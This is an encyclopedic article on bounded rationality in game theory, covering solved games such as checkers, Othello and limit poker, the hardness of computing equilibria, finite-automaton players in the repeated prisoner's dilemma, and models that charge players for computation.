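# Bounded Rationality in Large Games

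## What it means to solve a game, and why large games resist it

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on memory, time or computation. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, usually assumes that players have no such limits and find their best course of action however much calculation that takes. This assumption causes little trouble in small games. But chess, Go and poker have so many positions that no person or machine can examine them all, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how limited players behave in games of that size.

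### Trees, strategies and equilibria

The state space of a game is the set of all situations that can arise in it. Its game tree shows every possible course of play, with a branch for each move. A ply is one move by one player. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Ann and Bob play a zero-sum game that lasts at most three moves and ends with Bob paying Ann some number of dollars. Ann opens with Left or Right. After Left, Bob ends the game by paying either 3 or 1. After Right, Bob can stop and pay nothing, or he can hand the move back to Ann, who then picks a payment of 5 or 2. Backward induction solves such a game by working from its last moves back to its first. At the last move Ann would take 5, so Bob would stop and pay nothing instead of handing the move back. Right is therefore worth 0 to Ann, even though it could lead to a payment of 5. After Left,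 Bob would pay 1. Ann therefore opens with Left, and the game is worth 1 to her.

In many games the players cannot see everything. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a jack, a queen and a king. If a player holds the queen, the opponent may hold the jack or the king. These are two positions in the game tree, but the player cannot tell them apart and so must treat them alike. Such a group of positions is called an information set. In chess, where both players see the whole position, every information set contains a single position.

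A strategy specifies what a player does, possibly at random, at every information set, including those the player never expects to reach. Ann's strategy has to include her choice between 5 and 2 even though she opens with Left. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Backward induction found a Nash equilibrium for Ann and Bob. If Ann switches to Right, she gets 0 instead of 1, and if Bob changes his reply to Left, he loses 3 instead of 1.

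Real players rarely play an exact equilibrium, so theorists need a way to measure how far off they are. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy alone. Exploitability applies to a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, and is how much less the strategy earns against a best-responding opponent than equilibrium play would. If Ann always opens with Right and Bob best-responds, she gets 0 instead of the 1 that equilibrium play would have earned her, so her exploitability is 1.

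A program's exploitability can differ widely from its results in actual matches. The poker program Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008. Bowling and colleagues later measured its exploitability at about 235 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game, but it lost only about 22 thousandths per game to their own near-perfect program, Cepheus. Cepheus plays its equilibrium strategy and does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

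### Zermelo's theorem

According to Bowling and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that every finite two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information has a solution. In chess, this means every position falls into exactly one of three classes: the player to move can force a win, the opponent can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

The reasoning is backward induction on a grand scale. Label every finished game as a win, a loss or a draw for the player whose turn it would be. Then go back one ply. A position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, and a draw otherwise. The rules of chess on repetition and on long stretches without progress can bring every game to an end, so the labels eventually spread back to the opening position. Takizawa (2026), in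 *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the same rule as a formula. With V(p) for the value of position p to the player about to move,

V(p) = the largest value of −V(q) over all positions q that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign appears because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. A position in this formula includes any history that affects the rules, such as a count of repetitions.

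The theorem guarantees that the starting position of chess has a label, but finding it by this route would require working through the tree. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov even though no one knew whether White can force a win. The label by itself would not help a person at the board much either. If the opening position is a draw, every first move that keeps the draw has the same value, including moves after which a human opponent would almost certainly make a mistake.

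The computer proof for checkers shows how labels pass from later positions back to earlier ones. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) write a move as a pair of numbered squares, from one to the other. Suppose Black opens 09-13 and White replies 22-17. Black then has one legal move, a forced capture, and the program had proved the resulting position a draw, so White can be sure of at least a draw. For each of White's six other replies, the program proved only that Black gets at least a draw. That was enough to show that none of them is better for White than 22-17, so 09-13 is worth a draw. The program didn't need the exact values of those six replies, and skipping such work makes large proofs possible. With about b moves in each position, a search d plies deep covers roughly b^d positions. Alpha-beta search, which discards lines that cannot change the answer, needs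 only about b^(d/2) in the best case.

### Degrees of solution, and the sizes of games

Game researchers distinguish three strengths of solution, which go back to a 1994 thesis by Victor Allis. An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the starting position but may not supply a strategy. The usual example is Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. Mathematicians know that the first player can win, but nobody has a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value against any replies. A strong solution gives the value and the best play at every position that legal play can reach.

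The difference between weak and strong solutions matters a good deal once opponents make mistakes. Takizawa points out that a strategy guaranteeing a draw from a drawn starting position counts as a weak solution even if it misses a win made available by an opponent's error. He proposes an intermediate degree, the semi-strong solution, which gives exact best moves after any opponent error, as long as the program itself has kept to its prescribed moves. His weak proof for Othello, a disc-flipping game, on a reduced 6×6 board involved searching 1.3 billion positions, and his semi-strong proof involved searching 43 billion. An attempt to list every reachable position had passed 4.4 trillion when storage ran out.

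The sizes of the full games differ by far more than that, and their positions have been counted in different ways. Kenneth Chang's newspaper report on the checkers proof gives 765 positions for tic-tac-toe, counting rotations and mirror images as one. Schaeffer and colleagues counted checkers positions exactly, piece by piece, while Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, relies on a rough estimate for the standard 8×8 board. For chess, Tromp, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated the total by drawing 2 million random positions and determining, with helpers, which ones a legal game could produce. In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. Tromp's 2016 count of the legal ones is about 2 × 10^170.

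| Game | Positions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 765 (Chang) | Strongly solved, a draw |
| Heads-up limit hold'em (two-player poker with fixed bet sizes) | 3.16 × 10^17 (Bowling and colleagues) | Essentially weakly solved, the dealer has the advantage |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Weakly solved, a draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 (Takizawa) | Weakly solved, a draw |
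| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 (Tromp) | Unsolved |
| Go, 19×19 board | about 2 × 10^170 | Unsolved |

Chess was still unsolved in September 2026, when Elon Musk wrote that it "will be fully solved one day". His argument relied on pruning bad moves. Dornbusch (2026) replied in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* that chess programs already do this, and that solving the game is a much stricter requirement.

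Go has been solved only on very small boards. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, computed exact values for boards of up to 30 points. They used the rule that no move may recreate an earlier whole-board position, which makes a move's legality depend on the entire history of the game. On the 4×7 board, Black wins by all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but by only 12 under this one, so a seemingly minor rule can change the answer. The full board has twelve times as many points as the largest board they solved.

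### A tree too large to search

The method for solving two-player zero-sum games is known, so the difficulty is their size. Even with hidden information, a computer can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of that size.

The oldest method lists every complete strategy of each player in a table of payoffs and solves the table by linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints. The table is too large for all but toy games. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and only 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. Romanovskii in 1962, and Koller and co-workers in the 1990s, replaced the list of complete strategies with a list of the move sequences available to each player. The game tree has at least as many branches as there are sequences, so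 the problem no longer grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

Heads-up limit hold'em is small enough to be manageable, but its players still face 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Bowling and colleagues approached equilibrium by having a program play against itself for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, with nearly 11 terabytes of compressed data. They stopped at an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game and called the game "essentially" solved, because even a lifetime of perfect counterplay could not reliably distinguish the program from an exact solution. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands, and over that many hands luck alone can shift the average result by about a thousandth of a big blind.

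Koller and Pfeffer wrote in 1997 that full-scale poker was unlikely ever to be solved, so the poker result is a reason to be wary of calling any game impossible to solve. Chess is much further off, though. Takizawa's Othello proof searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions, at roughly 12 million a second for each gigahertz of each processor core. A billion cores at three gigahertz could repeat that search in under a minute. At the same speed, they would need about 4 × 10^20 years to visit every legal chess position once. A weak solution would require only some of those positions, but nobody knows how few. Takizawa suspects that chess may be the next big game to be solved, but thinks it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

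### Games that are hard even when written down

Outside the two-player zero-sum class, finding an equilibrium can be hard even when every payoff is known. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, explains why this guarantee makes the problem unusual in complexity theory. The familiar hard problems, called NP-complete, ask whether a solution exists, such as whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A Nash equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty lies in finding one.

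In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class, and Chen and Deng then showed the same for the two-player case. Solving a PPAD problem is like following a one-way path through an enormous maze from a known starting point. Each step is easy to follow, and the path must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time method solves all such problems.

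Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier only up to a point. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness result to epsilon-equilibria in which epsilon shrinks as the game grows. Tsaknakis and Spirakis found a polynomial-time method for two-player games, but it guarantees only a weak approximation, in which a player could still gain up to about a third of the payoff range by switching strategies.

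Choosing among equilibria is a further difficulty. In a zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so a player who has found one can use it safely. Other games may have several equilibria with very different payoffs, and a strategy from one may do badly against an opponent playing another. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete.

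### Simon's idea and five kinds of limited player

The American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon raised the underlying objection decades before these results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that economic theory assumed people have knowledge and powers of calculation that no living creature has, and that a theory of choice should start from what people can actually know and calculate. He called this approach bounded rationality. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best.

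Simon's idea leaves open which limit matters, and theorists have since built it into games in five main ways. Some restrict memory, so that a player can follow only strategies simple enough for a small machine to carry out. Others have the player weigh the time and effort of further calculation against the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking longer. In a third approach, as in chess programs, the player looks ahead a limited number of plies (the lookahead depth) and judges the positions there with an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without playing it out.

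Models of error drop the assumption that players always pick the best action they have found. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each player's behaviour accounts for the others' mistakes. The remaining approach, abstraction, changes the game instead of the player's reasoning. It treats similar situations or moves as the same, which gives a smaller game that a computer can solve. The player then uses that solution in the original game.

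## Players with limited memory

The usual way to limit a player's memory is to treat the player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies one action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. The machine's only memory is its current state, so it continues in the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state. Robert Aumann suggested the model in 1981 for games that the same players repeat many times, and most later work applies it to one such game.

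In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repeating the game lets each player reward or punish what the other did earlier.

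### Tit-for-tat and the grim trigger

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Each needs two states, called Friendly and Hostile here, and starts in Friendly.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
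| Tit-for-tat | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Tit-for-tat | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |

Tit-for-tat differs only in returning to Friendly when the opponent cooperates again. Other strategies need more memory. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) includes a strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives, which takes at least four states. *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*, a chapter of Rubinstein's 1998 textbook *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives an example that no finite machine can play: cooperate once, defect once, cooperate once, defect twice, cooperate once, defect three times, and so on forever.

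### A hundred rounds

The prisoner's dilemma has simple rules, but 100 rounds of it make an enormous game. A strategy has to cover every possible history, and Halpern counts 2^(2^n − 1) strategies for n rounds. For 100 rounds that number has about 4 × 10^29 digits, more than there are letters in all the world's books, as Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*.

In any equilibrium, players without memory limits defect in all 100 rounds. Suppose instead that some equilibrium included cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates. That player could gain by defecting in that round, and the opponent could not retaliate, because both players were already going to defect in every later round.

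Now let both players use the grim trigger, which earns each of them 300. If one of them switches to a strategy that first defects in round t, that player gets 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round t and at most 1 in each round after it:

3(t − 1) + 5 + (100 − t) = 2t + 102.

Defecting only in round 100 earns 302, while defecting first in round 99 earns 300, no more than cooperating throughout. A machine gains only by waiting until the last round to defect, so it has to count rounds. As long as the opponent cooperates, the machine receives the same input every round, and if it returned to an earlier state it would repeat the same loop. It needs 100 different states to cooperate 99 times and then defect. If neither player can use more than 99 states, no deviation gains anything, and a pair of grim triggers is a Nash equilibrium.

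The cap must also allow at least two states, since a one-state machine cannot punish defection. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any cap, so limited memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit. A machine with 50 states can cooperate 49 times, defect once and start over. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 in rounds 50 and 100, 0 in round 51 when tit-for-tat retaliates, and 3 in the other 97 rounds, for a total of 301. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium only if the cap is below 50 states.

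### How much memory destroys cooperation

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents Neyman's result in the simple form above, for machines with at least two states and fewer states than rounds. The theorem in Neyman (1985), *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds, n, and both players' caps lie between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. With k = 10, players can average more than 2.9 in equilibrium even if their machines have as many as n^10 states, far more than they need to count the rounds.

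The equilibrium works by using up those states. Rubinstein's textbook shows this in a simpler game with the same payoffs, in which players either continue or stop, and the game ends as soon as one of them stops. Each machine has B states and begins by sending one of B − 2 messages, chosen at random, which the other machine must repeat back in every later round. A machine that gets the wrong reply stops the game. Each machine needs nearly all of its B states to be able to repeat any possible message.

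A player who wants to stop in the last of T rounds and collect an extra 2 must use about T − 1 states to count rounds instead of answering messages. The player then gains 2 if one particular message arrives, but fails to answer T − 1 other equally likely messages. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no separate messages, so Neyman's players send theirs through their opening moves, which Rubinstein (2021) calls "a password to heaven" in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*.

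Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994), in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, found how much memory is too much. By Halpern's account, if both machines have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is defection in every round. For 100 rounds this is about 6 × 10^29 states. In the other direction, suppose at least one player has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where

c = ε / (12(1 + ε)).

If the number of states is kept below a certain limit, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε per round. For ε = 0.1, the limit doubles with every 132 rounds added to the game. Cooperation can therefore survive unless memory grows exponentially with the length of the game. These theorems apply only to sufficiently long games and do not settle what happens in exactly 100 rounds when machines have a few hundred states.

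Extra memory matters little in zero-sum games too, unless the advantage is exponential. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A machine with n states can pick a random sequence of n choices and repeat it. To beat it, the opponent has to discover which of the 2^n possible sequences the machine picked. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that as both machines grow, the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, even if the larger machine's size is any fixed power of the smaller's. But against an opponent with 3^n states, an n-state machine eventually loses nearly every round when n is large.

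### A price on states instead of a cap

A model can limit a player's memory by capping the number of states or by subtracting a fixed amount from the player's payoff for each state used. The two have similar effects in Rubinstein's stopping game. Stopping in the last of T rounds gains 2 but takes T − 1 more states than never stopping, so playing to the end is an equilibrium if each state reduces the payoff by at least 2/(T − 1). For 100 rounds, that is about 0.02 per state.

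If the prisoner's dilemma instead goes on forever and players care about their average payoff per round, players without memory costs can sustain a wide range of outcomes, a result called the folk theorem. Papers on this game usually set a lone defector's payoff at 4 instead of 5. Any pair of average payoffs the game can produce is then an equilibrium outcome if each player gets at least 1, the amount that defecting guarantees. On a graph with one player's average on each axis, these pairs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). Neyman proved that long finite games with capped machines have nearly the same set of equilibrium payoffs, provided the caps grow with the length of the game but stay well below exponential.

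In Rubinstein's 1986 model, each player wants the highest average payoff and, among the machines that achieve it, prefers the one with the fewest states. A pair of grim triggers is no longer stable. Neither player ever enters the Hostile state, so either can drop it and get the same payoff with one fewer state. But the resulting machine always cooperates, and the best reply to it is to defect in every round.

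A threat survives only if it is part of normal play. Rubinstein describes two pairs of machines that meet this condition. In one pair, the machines take turns defecting. Each alternates between a Take state, in which it defects, and a Give state, in which it cooperates. It leaves Take only after the other machine has cooperated, so a machine that refuses to cooperate prolongs the other's defection. Each player's average payoff is 2.

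In the other pair, each machine begins in a state called Showoff and defects. It moves to Cooperative only if the other player also defects, and returns to Showoff if the other player defects later. Both players therefore defect once, showing that they can punish, and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3. A player who dropped a state would average less against this machine: 2.5 by always defecting or 0 by always cooperating.

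Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out which payoffs remain possible. They start from the fact that a player facing a machine with m states never needs more than m states to respond optimally. Since players prefer to avoid extra states, the two machines in an equilibrium must be the same size.

It also follows that whenever one player repeats an action, the other must repeat the action that went with it. Otherwise one player would be using states to track a change that the opponent's moves already reveal. Rubinstein's textbook compares this to two paratroopers, one of whom must jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second doesn't need to count and can jump after the first.

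In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium play can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or mix the two outcomes in which only one player defects, but it cannot combine outcomes from both pairs. The four-sided region of payoffs shrinks to two crossing lines, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1). Because even the smallest penalty for complexity has this effect, Abreu and Rubinstein wrote of a "striking discontinuity" between strategies with and without such a penalty.

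The 1986 paper also used a stricter test, in which each machine must remain the best choice in every later round. The pair that begins in Showoff fails because neither player needs that state after the first round. Only constant defection or some form of turn-taking passes. Rubinstein compared the loss of an unused state to institutions and abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

### Later versions of the price

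How much the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks depends on which kinds of complexity the model penalizes. Rubinstein's textbook includes two variants from 1990. In addition to the number of states, Banks and Sundaram penalized transitions between states, to reflect the effort of monitoring the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only constant defection in equilibrium. Neme and Quintas allowed players infinitely many states, which restored the full set of folk-theorem payoffs.

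Hubie Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, argued that the players in Rubinstein's model simplify their machines too carelessly. A player who drops the Hostile state from a grim trigger, which punishes defection, saves a state but gives the opponent a reason to defect. In Chen's "lean equilibrium", a player switches to a simpler machine only if neither player could then gain by changing machines. A pair of grim triggers is a lean equilibrium because the only one-state machine that is a best response always cooperates, and the other player would exploit it.

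The price changes the result again if players may choose their machines at random, as Hernández and Solan (2014) show in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. Each player's total payoff in their model is

average payoff per round − c × number of states.

A pair of average payoffs is a bounded computational capacity equilibrium payoff if, as c shrinks to 0, equilibria of this game come arbitrarily close to it and the total cost of their machines also shrinks to 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, every pair in the folk-theorem region that gives both players more than 1 is such a payoff.

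The equilibrium begins with a punishment phase, so neither player can drop the states used for punishment. The players then go through a long fixed sequence of moves, which the paper calls babbling, before settling into the cycle that produces the target payoffs. To save memory, the machines reuse some of the babbling states in this cycle. A reused state accepts two different moves from the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could cheat. The players choose these states at random to hide them, and a wrong guess leads to punishment. If using more memory did not reduce a player's payoff, an opponent could build a huge machine to find the reused states and exploit them. The reduction in payoff prevents this, so here it protects a wide range of outcomes instead of ruling them out.

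### What a count of states leaves out

All these models count the states a machine needs to play its strategy, but not the work of finding the machine. Rubinstein said so in 1986, and he concedes in his textbook that choosing a machine can be harder than choosing an ordinary strategy, because the player must weigh payoff against simplicity. One defence is that the person who chooses the strategy and the person who carries it out may be different. Hernández and Solan give the example of an employer who can think at length about how to train a salesperson, while the salesperson has to follow the training with a limited memory. This describes some organisations well, but it is less convincing for a chess player, who has to do both jobs.

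Finding a good machine can be hard. If the opponent's machine is known and has m states, the problem is manageable, since the player needs to consider only m situations. With k such opponents, there can be mᵏ combinations of states, and Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that computing a best-response automaton becomes hard when the number of opponents can grow. Ben-Porath showed in 1990 that it is also hard against a single opponent who chooses among several machines at random. Players face such an opponent in Neyman's equilibrium and in Hernández and Solan's, so those who could not solve the problem might not realise that cheating would not benefit them. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, use a richer kind of machine with limits on running time and storage, because they think automata do not adequately describe how intelligent agents decide.

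Cooperation under Neyman's password lasts because each machine has too few free states to count the rounds, and *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern "will collapse in the presence of noise". If one move is misread during the opening, two players willing to cooperate could end up defecting permanently. Rubinstein also finds it artificial for players to use their moves as a code.

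A cap on states cannot explain cooperation in short games, such as one of ten rounds, because almost anyone can count to ten. The economist Roy Radner offered another explanation, epsilon-equilibrium, in which players may not bother to deviate for a small gain. In the 100-round game, the gain is only 2 on top of 300. But Rubinstein points out in his textbook that a player who ignores a gain of 2 would also cooperate in a single round, where defecting is plainly better. He also doubts that people would stop his stopping game immediately, even if it were short and they had all the time and talent needed to analyse it. He suspects the real reason is that proof by induction, though standard in mathematics, is not part of ordinary human reasoning.

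## Players who pay for computation

The number of states in an automaton measures how much a player must remember, but not how long the player must think. A small program can finish immediately on one input and run for years on another. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) built a more general model in which any resource a player's computation uses lowers the player's payoff.

### Machine games

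In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure a real computer can, and this machine then plays for them. It takes the player's private information as input, may toss coins, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or the effort of replacing a familiar strategy with a new one. Player i's payoff is

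uᵢ(t, a, c),

where t lists the players' private information, a their actions, and c the complexity of their computations. The payoff can depend on the other players' complexity as well, as in a quiz where a contestant only has to be quicker than the rivals. Nash equilibrium keeps its usual meaning, with machines in place of strategies.

Halpern and Pass introduce the idea with a one-player bet. The player sees a random odd number with n binary digits and says whether it is prime. A right answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong answer costs 1,000 dollars, and declining to answer earns 1 dollar. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If working it out costs k dollars, the player nets 2 − k dollars and should decline when k exceeds 1.

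A player who guesses and is right with probability p expects 2p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is more than the safe dollar only if p is above about 99.9%. About 97% of odd numbers around 2^100 are composite, so always answering "composite" would lose about 27 dollars on average. The size at which testing a number costs more than 1 dollar depends on the player's equipment. An ordinary laptop can test a number near 2^100 almost instantly, while a person with pencil and paper should take the safe dollar at much smaller sizes.

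In this bet, unlike in ordinary games, the best policy before the number arrives may not be the best one for the number that arrives. Declining may be best beforehand, but if the number happens to be prime, the machine that immediately prints "prime" wins 2 dollars without computing anything. Halpern and Pass therefore judge a machine by its average result over all inputs.

Penalizing players for using memory explains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma more simply than Neyman's passwords do. Halpern and Pass feed each machine the opponent's last move, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires counting the rounds. If players discount a payoff in round m by a factor of δ^m, that gain is worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds. With δ = 0.95 and 100 rounds, it is about 0.012, and any larger penalty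 for memory makes a pair of tit-for-tat players an equilibrium. By contrast, any positive penalty per state stops a pair of grim triggers from being an equilibrium in the infinitely repeated game, as *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) points out.

The tit-for-tat result depends heavily on discounting, which shrinks the gain from defecting in the last round almost to nothing. Without discounting, the argument needs a penalty for memory use that keeps rising as the game gets longer. Halpern and Pass propose a direct test in which players see a counter of the rounds remaining. If they then defect more, keeping count was probably a burden.

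### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for a strategy that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises. If Ann and Bob both randomise equally, each averages 0 from the game and ends up with −2 after the subtraction. If Ann played rock every time instead, she would still average 0 from the game but would end up with −1.

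The same reasoning rules out every other pair of strategies. Suppose Ann randomises in some equilibrium. Her expected payoff before costs is an average of what her individual moves earn against Bob, so at least one move earns as much as the mixture. Playing that move every time has a lower cost, so she would switch. Bob would do the same, so both players must be using fixed moves. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because either player gains by changing to the winning move when their moves are the same, and the loser gains by changing when they differ.

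The argument works for any positive charge on randomising, however small. But if both players choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain more than the charge by deviating, so they are still in an epsilon-equilibrium, with epsilon equal to the charge.

Rock-paper-scissors can have no equilibrium even when the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. Equilibrium requires playing each move with probability one third, but a machine that tosses at most T fair coins can only produce probabilities of the form m/2^T, where m is a whole number, and none of these equals one third. A player can get exact thirds by tossing twice, playing rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, and starting again after two tails. But this can take any number of tosses, so it sometimes runs past the free steps. A player who gives up after 10,000 tails in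 a row and plays rock comes so close to equal chances that the lack of an equilibrium has no practical importance.

Halpern and Pass see charging players for computation as a plausible reason why people randomise badly. Tennis players, for example, change the direction of their serves too often to be random. Halpern and Pass find an equilibrium of a simplified serving game in which the server stretches a short random sequence into a long one that only looks random. The receiver doesn't try to predict the serves because the charge for the computation would exceed the gain.

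If randomising is free, an equilibrium is guaranteed when there are finitely many deterministic machines and possible inputs, and a computer can calculate the payoffs and probabilities. Players may choose among the machines at random, and only the machine they draw incurs a computing cost. Each machine can then be treated as a move in an ordinary finite game, with the computing costs already subtracted from the payoffs, so Nash's theorem supplies an equilibrium. Its probabilities may be irrational numbers, but Halpern and Pass prove that some equilibrium always has probabilities a Turing machine can calculate, and that a machine can draw its moves with those probabilities.

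Whether players can realistically randomise without effort depends on what a mixed strategy means. Robert Aumann proposed reading it as the other players' uncertainty about a choice that is in fact fixed, in which case no player randomises. If players have to produce the randomness themselves, doing so takes effort.

### The factoring game and the price of a chess program

Computing costs can also change who wins a game. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, describes a factoring game in which one player names an n-bit number and the other tries to find its prime factors. If the second player succeeds, the first pays 1; otherwise the second pays 1. Without computing costs, the second player always wins, because a long enough search will find the factors of any number. For large n, the first player wins in practice, because multiplying two large primes is easy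 but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, hard.

Their main example is a computer chess match for 100,000 dollars. White and Black each choose between program A, which costs 10,000 dollars, and a stronger program B, which costs 50,000. The example ignores draws.

| White's program | Black's program | White's chance of winning | White's net gain (thousand dollars) | Black's net gain (thousand dollars) |
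|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 55% | 45 | 35 |
| A | B | 13% | 3 | 37 |
| B | A | 93% | 43 | −3 |
| B | B | 51% | 1 | −1 |

Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, whatever Black does. That is worth 38,000 dollars, less than the extra 40,000 the program costs, so White does not buy it. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, worth 42,000 dollars, so Black buys it. In the only equilibrium, Black wins 87% of the time, even though White has the better chances whenever both sides use the same program.

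Subtracting costs from the payoffs of a zero-sum game means that they no longer add up to a constant, which can make the game hard to solve. Ben-Sasson and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an imaginary game in which each player pays the cost of their program to the opponent, so the total payoff is constant again. Neither player's incentives change, because the money a player receives depends only on the opponent's choice. In the chess example, White's payoffs in the imaginary game are 55 for A against A, 53 for A against B, 53 for B against A and 51 for B against B. White picks A, Black picks B, and the value is 53. Subtracting Black's cost of 50 gives White's real gain, the 3 in the table.

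A computer can therefore solve a two-player zero-sum game with strategy costs as easily as one without them. Any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and simple learning rules lead players to equilibrium when they repeat the game. The theorem requires each player's cost to depend only on that player's own strategy. This is true of buying a program, but not of a chess player's thinking time, which also depends on the positions the opponent creates.

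Ben-Sasson and colleagues left the factoring game unsolved. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) solved it by multiplying a player's payoff by (1 − δ)^t after t steps of computation. A player with a faster computer has a smaller δ, because each step takes less real time. If the two players' values of δ aren't too different, an equilibrium in which the first player wins exists exactly when factoring is hard on average for some set of numbers that can be generated quickly.

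The same discount gives an equilibrium to a game that otherwise has none, not even an approximate one. Two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins the pot. Whatever one player names, the other can name something bigger. In Fortnow and Santhanam's version, both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the prize is worth nearly nothing to either by the time they finish.

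### Changing plans during the computation

A player who pays for computation may discover partway through that further computation isn't worth the cost. Nash equilibrium only requires the choice of machine to be optimal at the start. Sequential equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to be the best available at every information set, given the player's beliefs about the position, even at information sets the player never expected to reach.

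*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) applies sequential equilibrium to games in which players pay for computation. All histories that leave a player's machine in the same state form one information set, because the machine cannot tell them apart. A player who picks a machine with few states to reduce computation costs is therefore choosing to forget. When players forget, it can matter whether they commit to a plan at the start or reconsider at each step. The two corresponding versions of sequential equilibrium agree here under natural assumptions about costs. If the set of available machines is finite, the version with commitment exists whenever a Nash equilibrium does.

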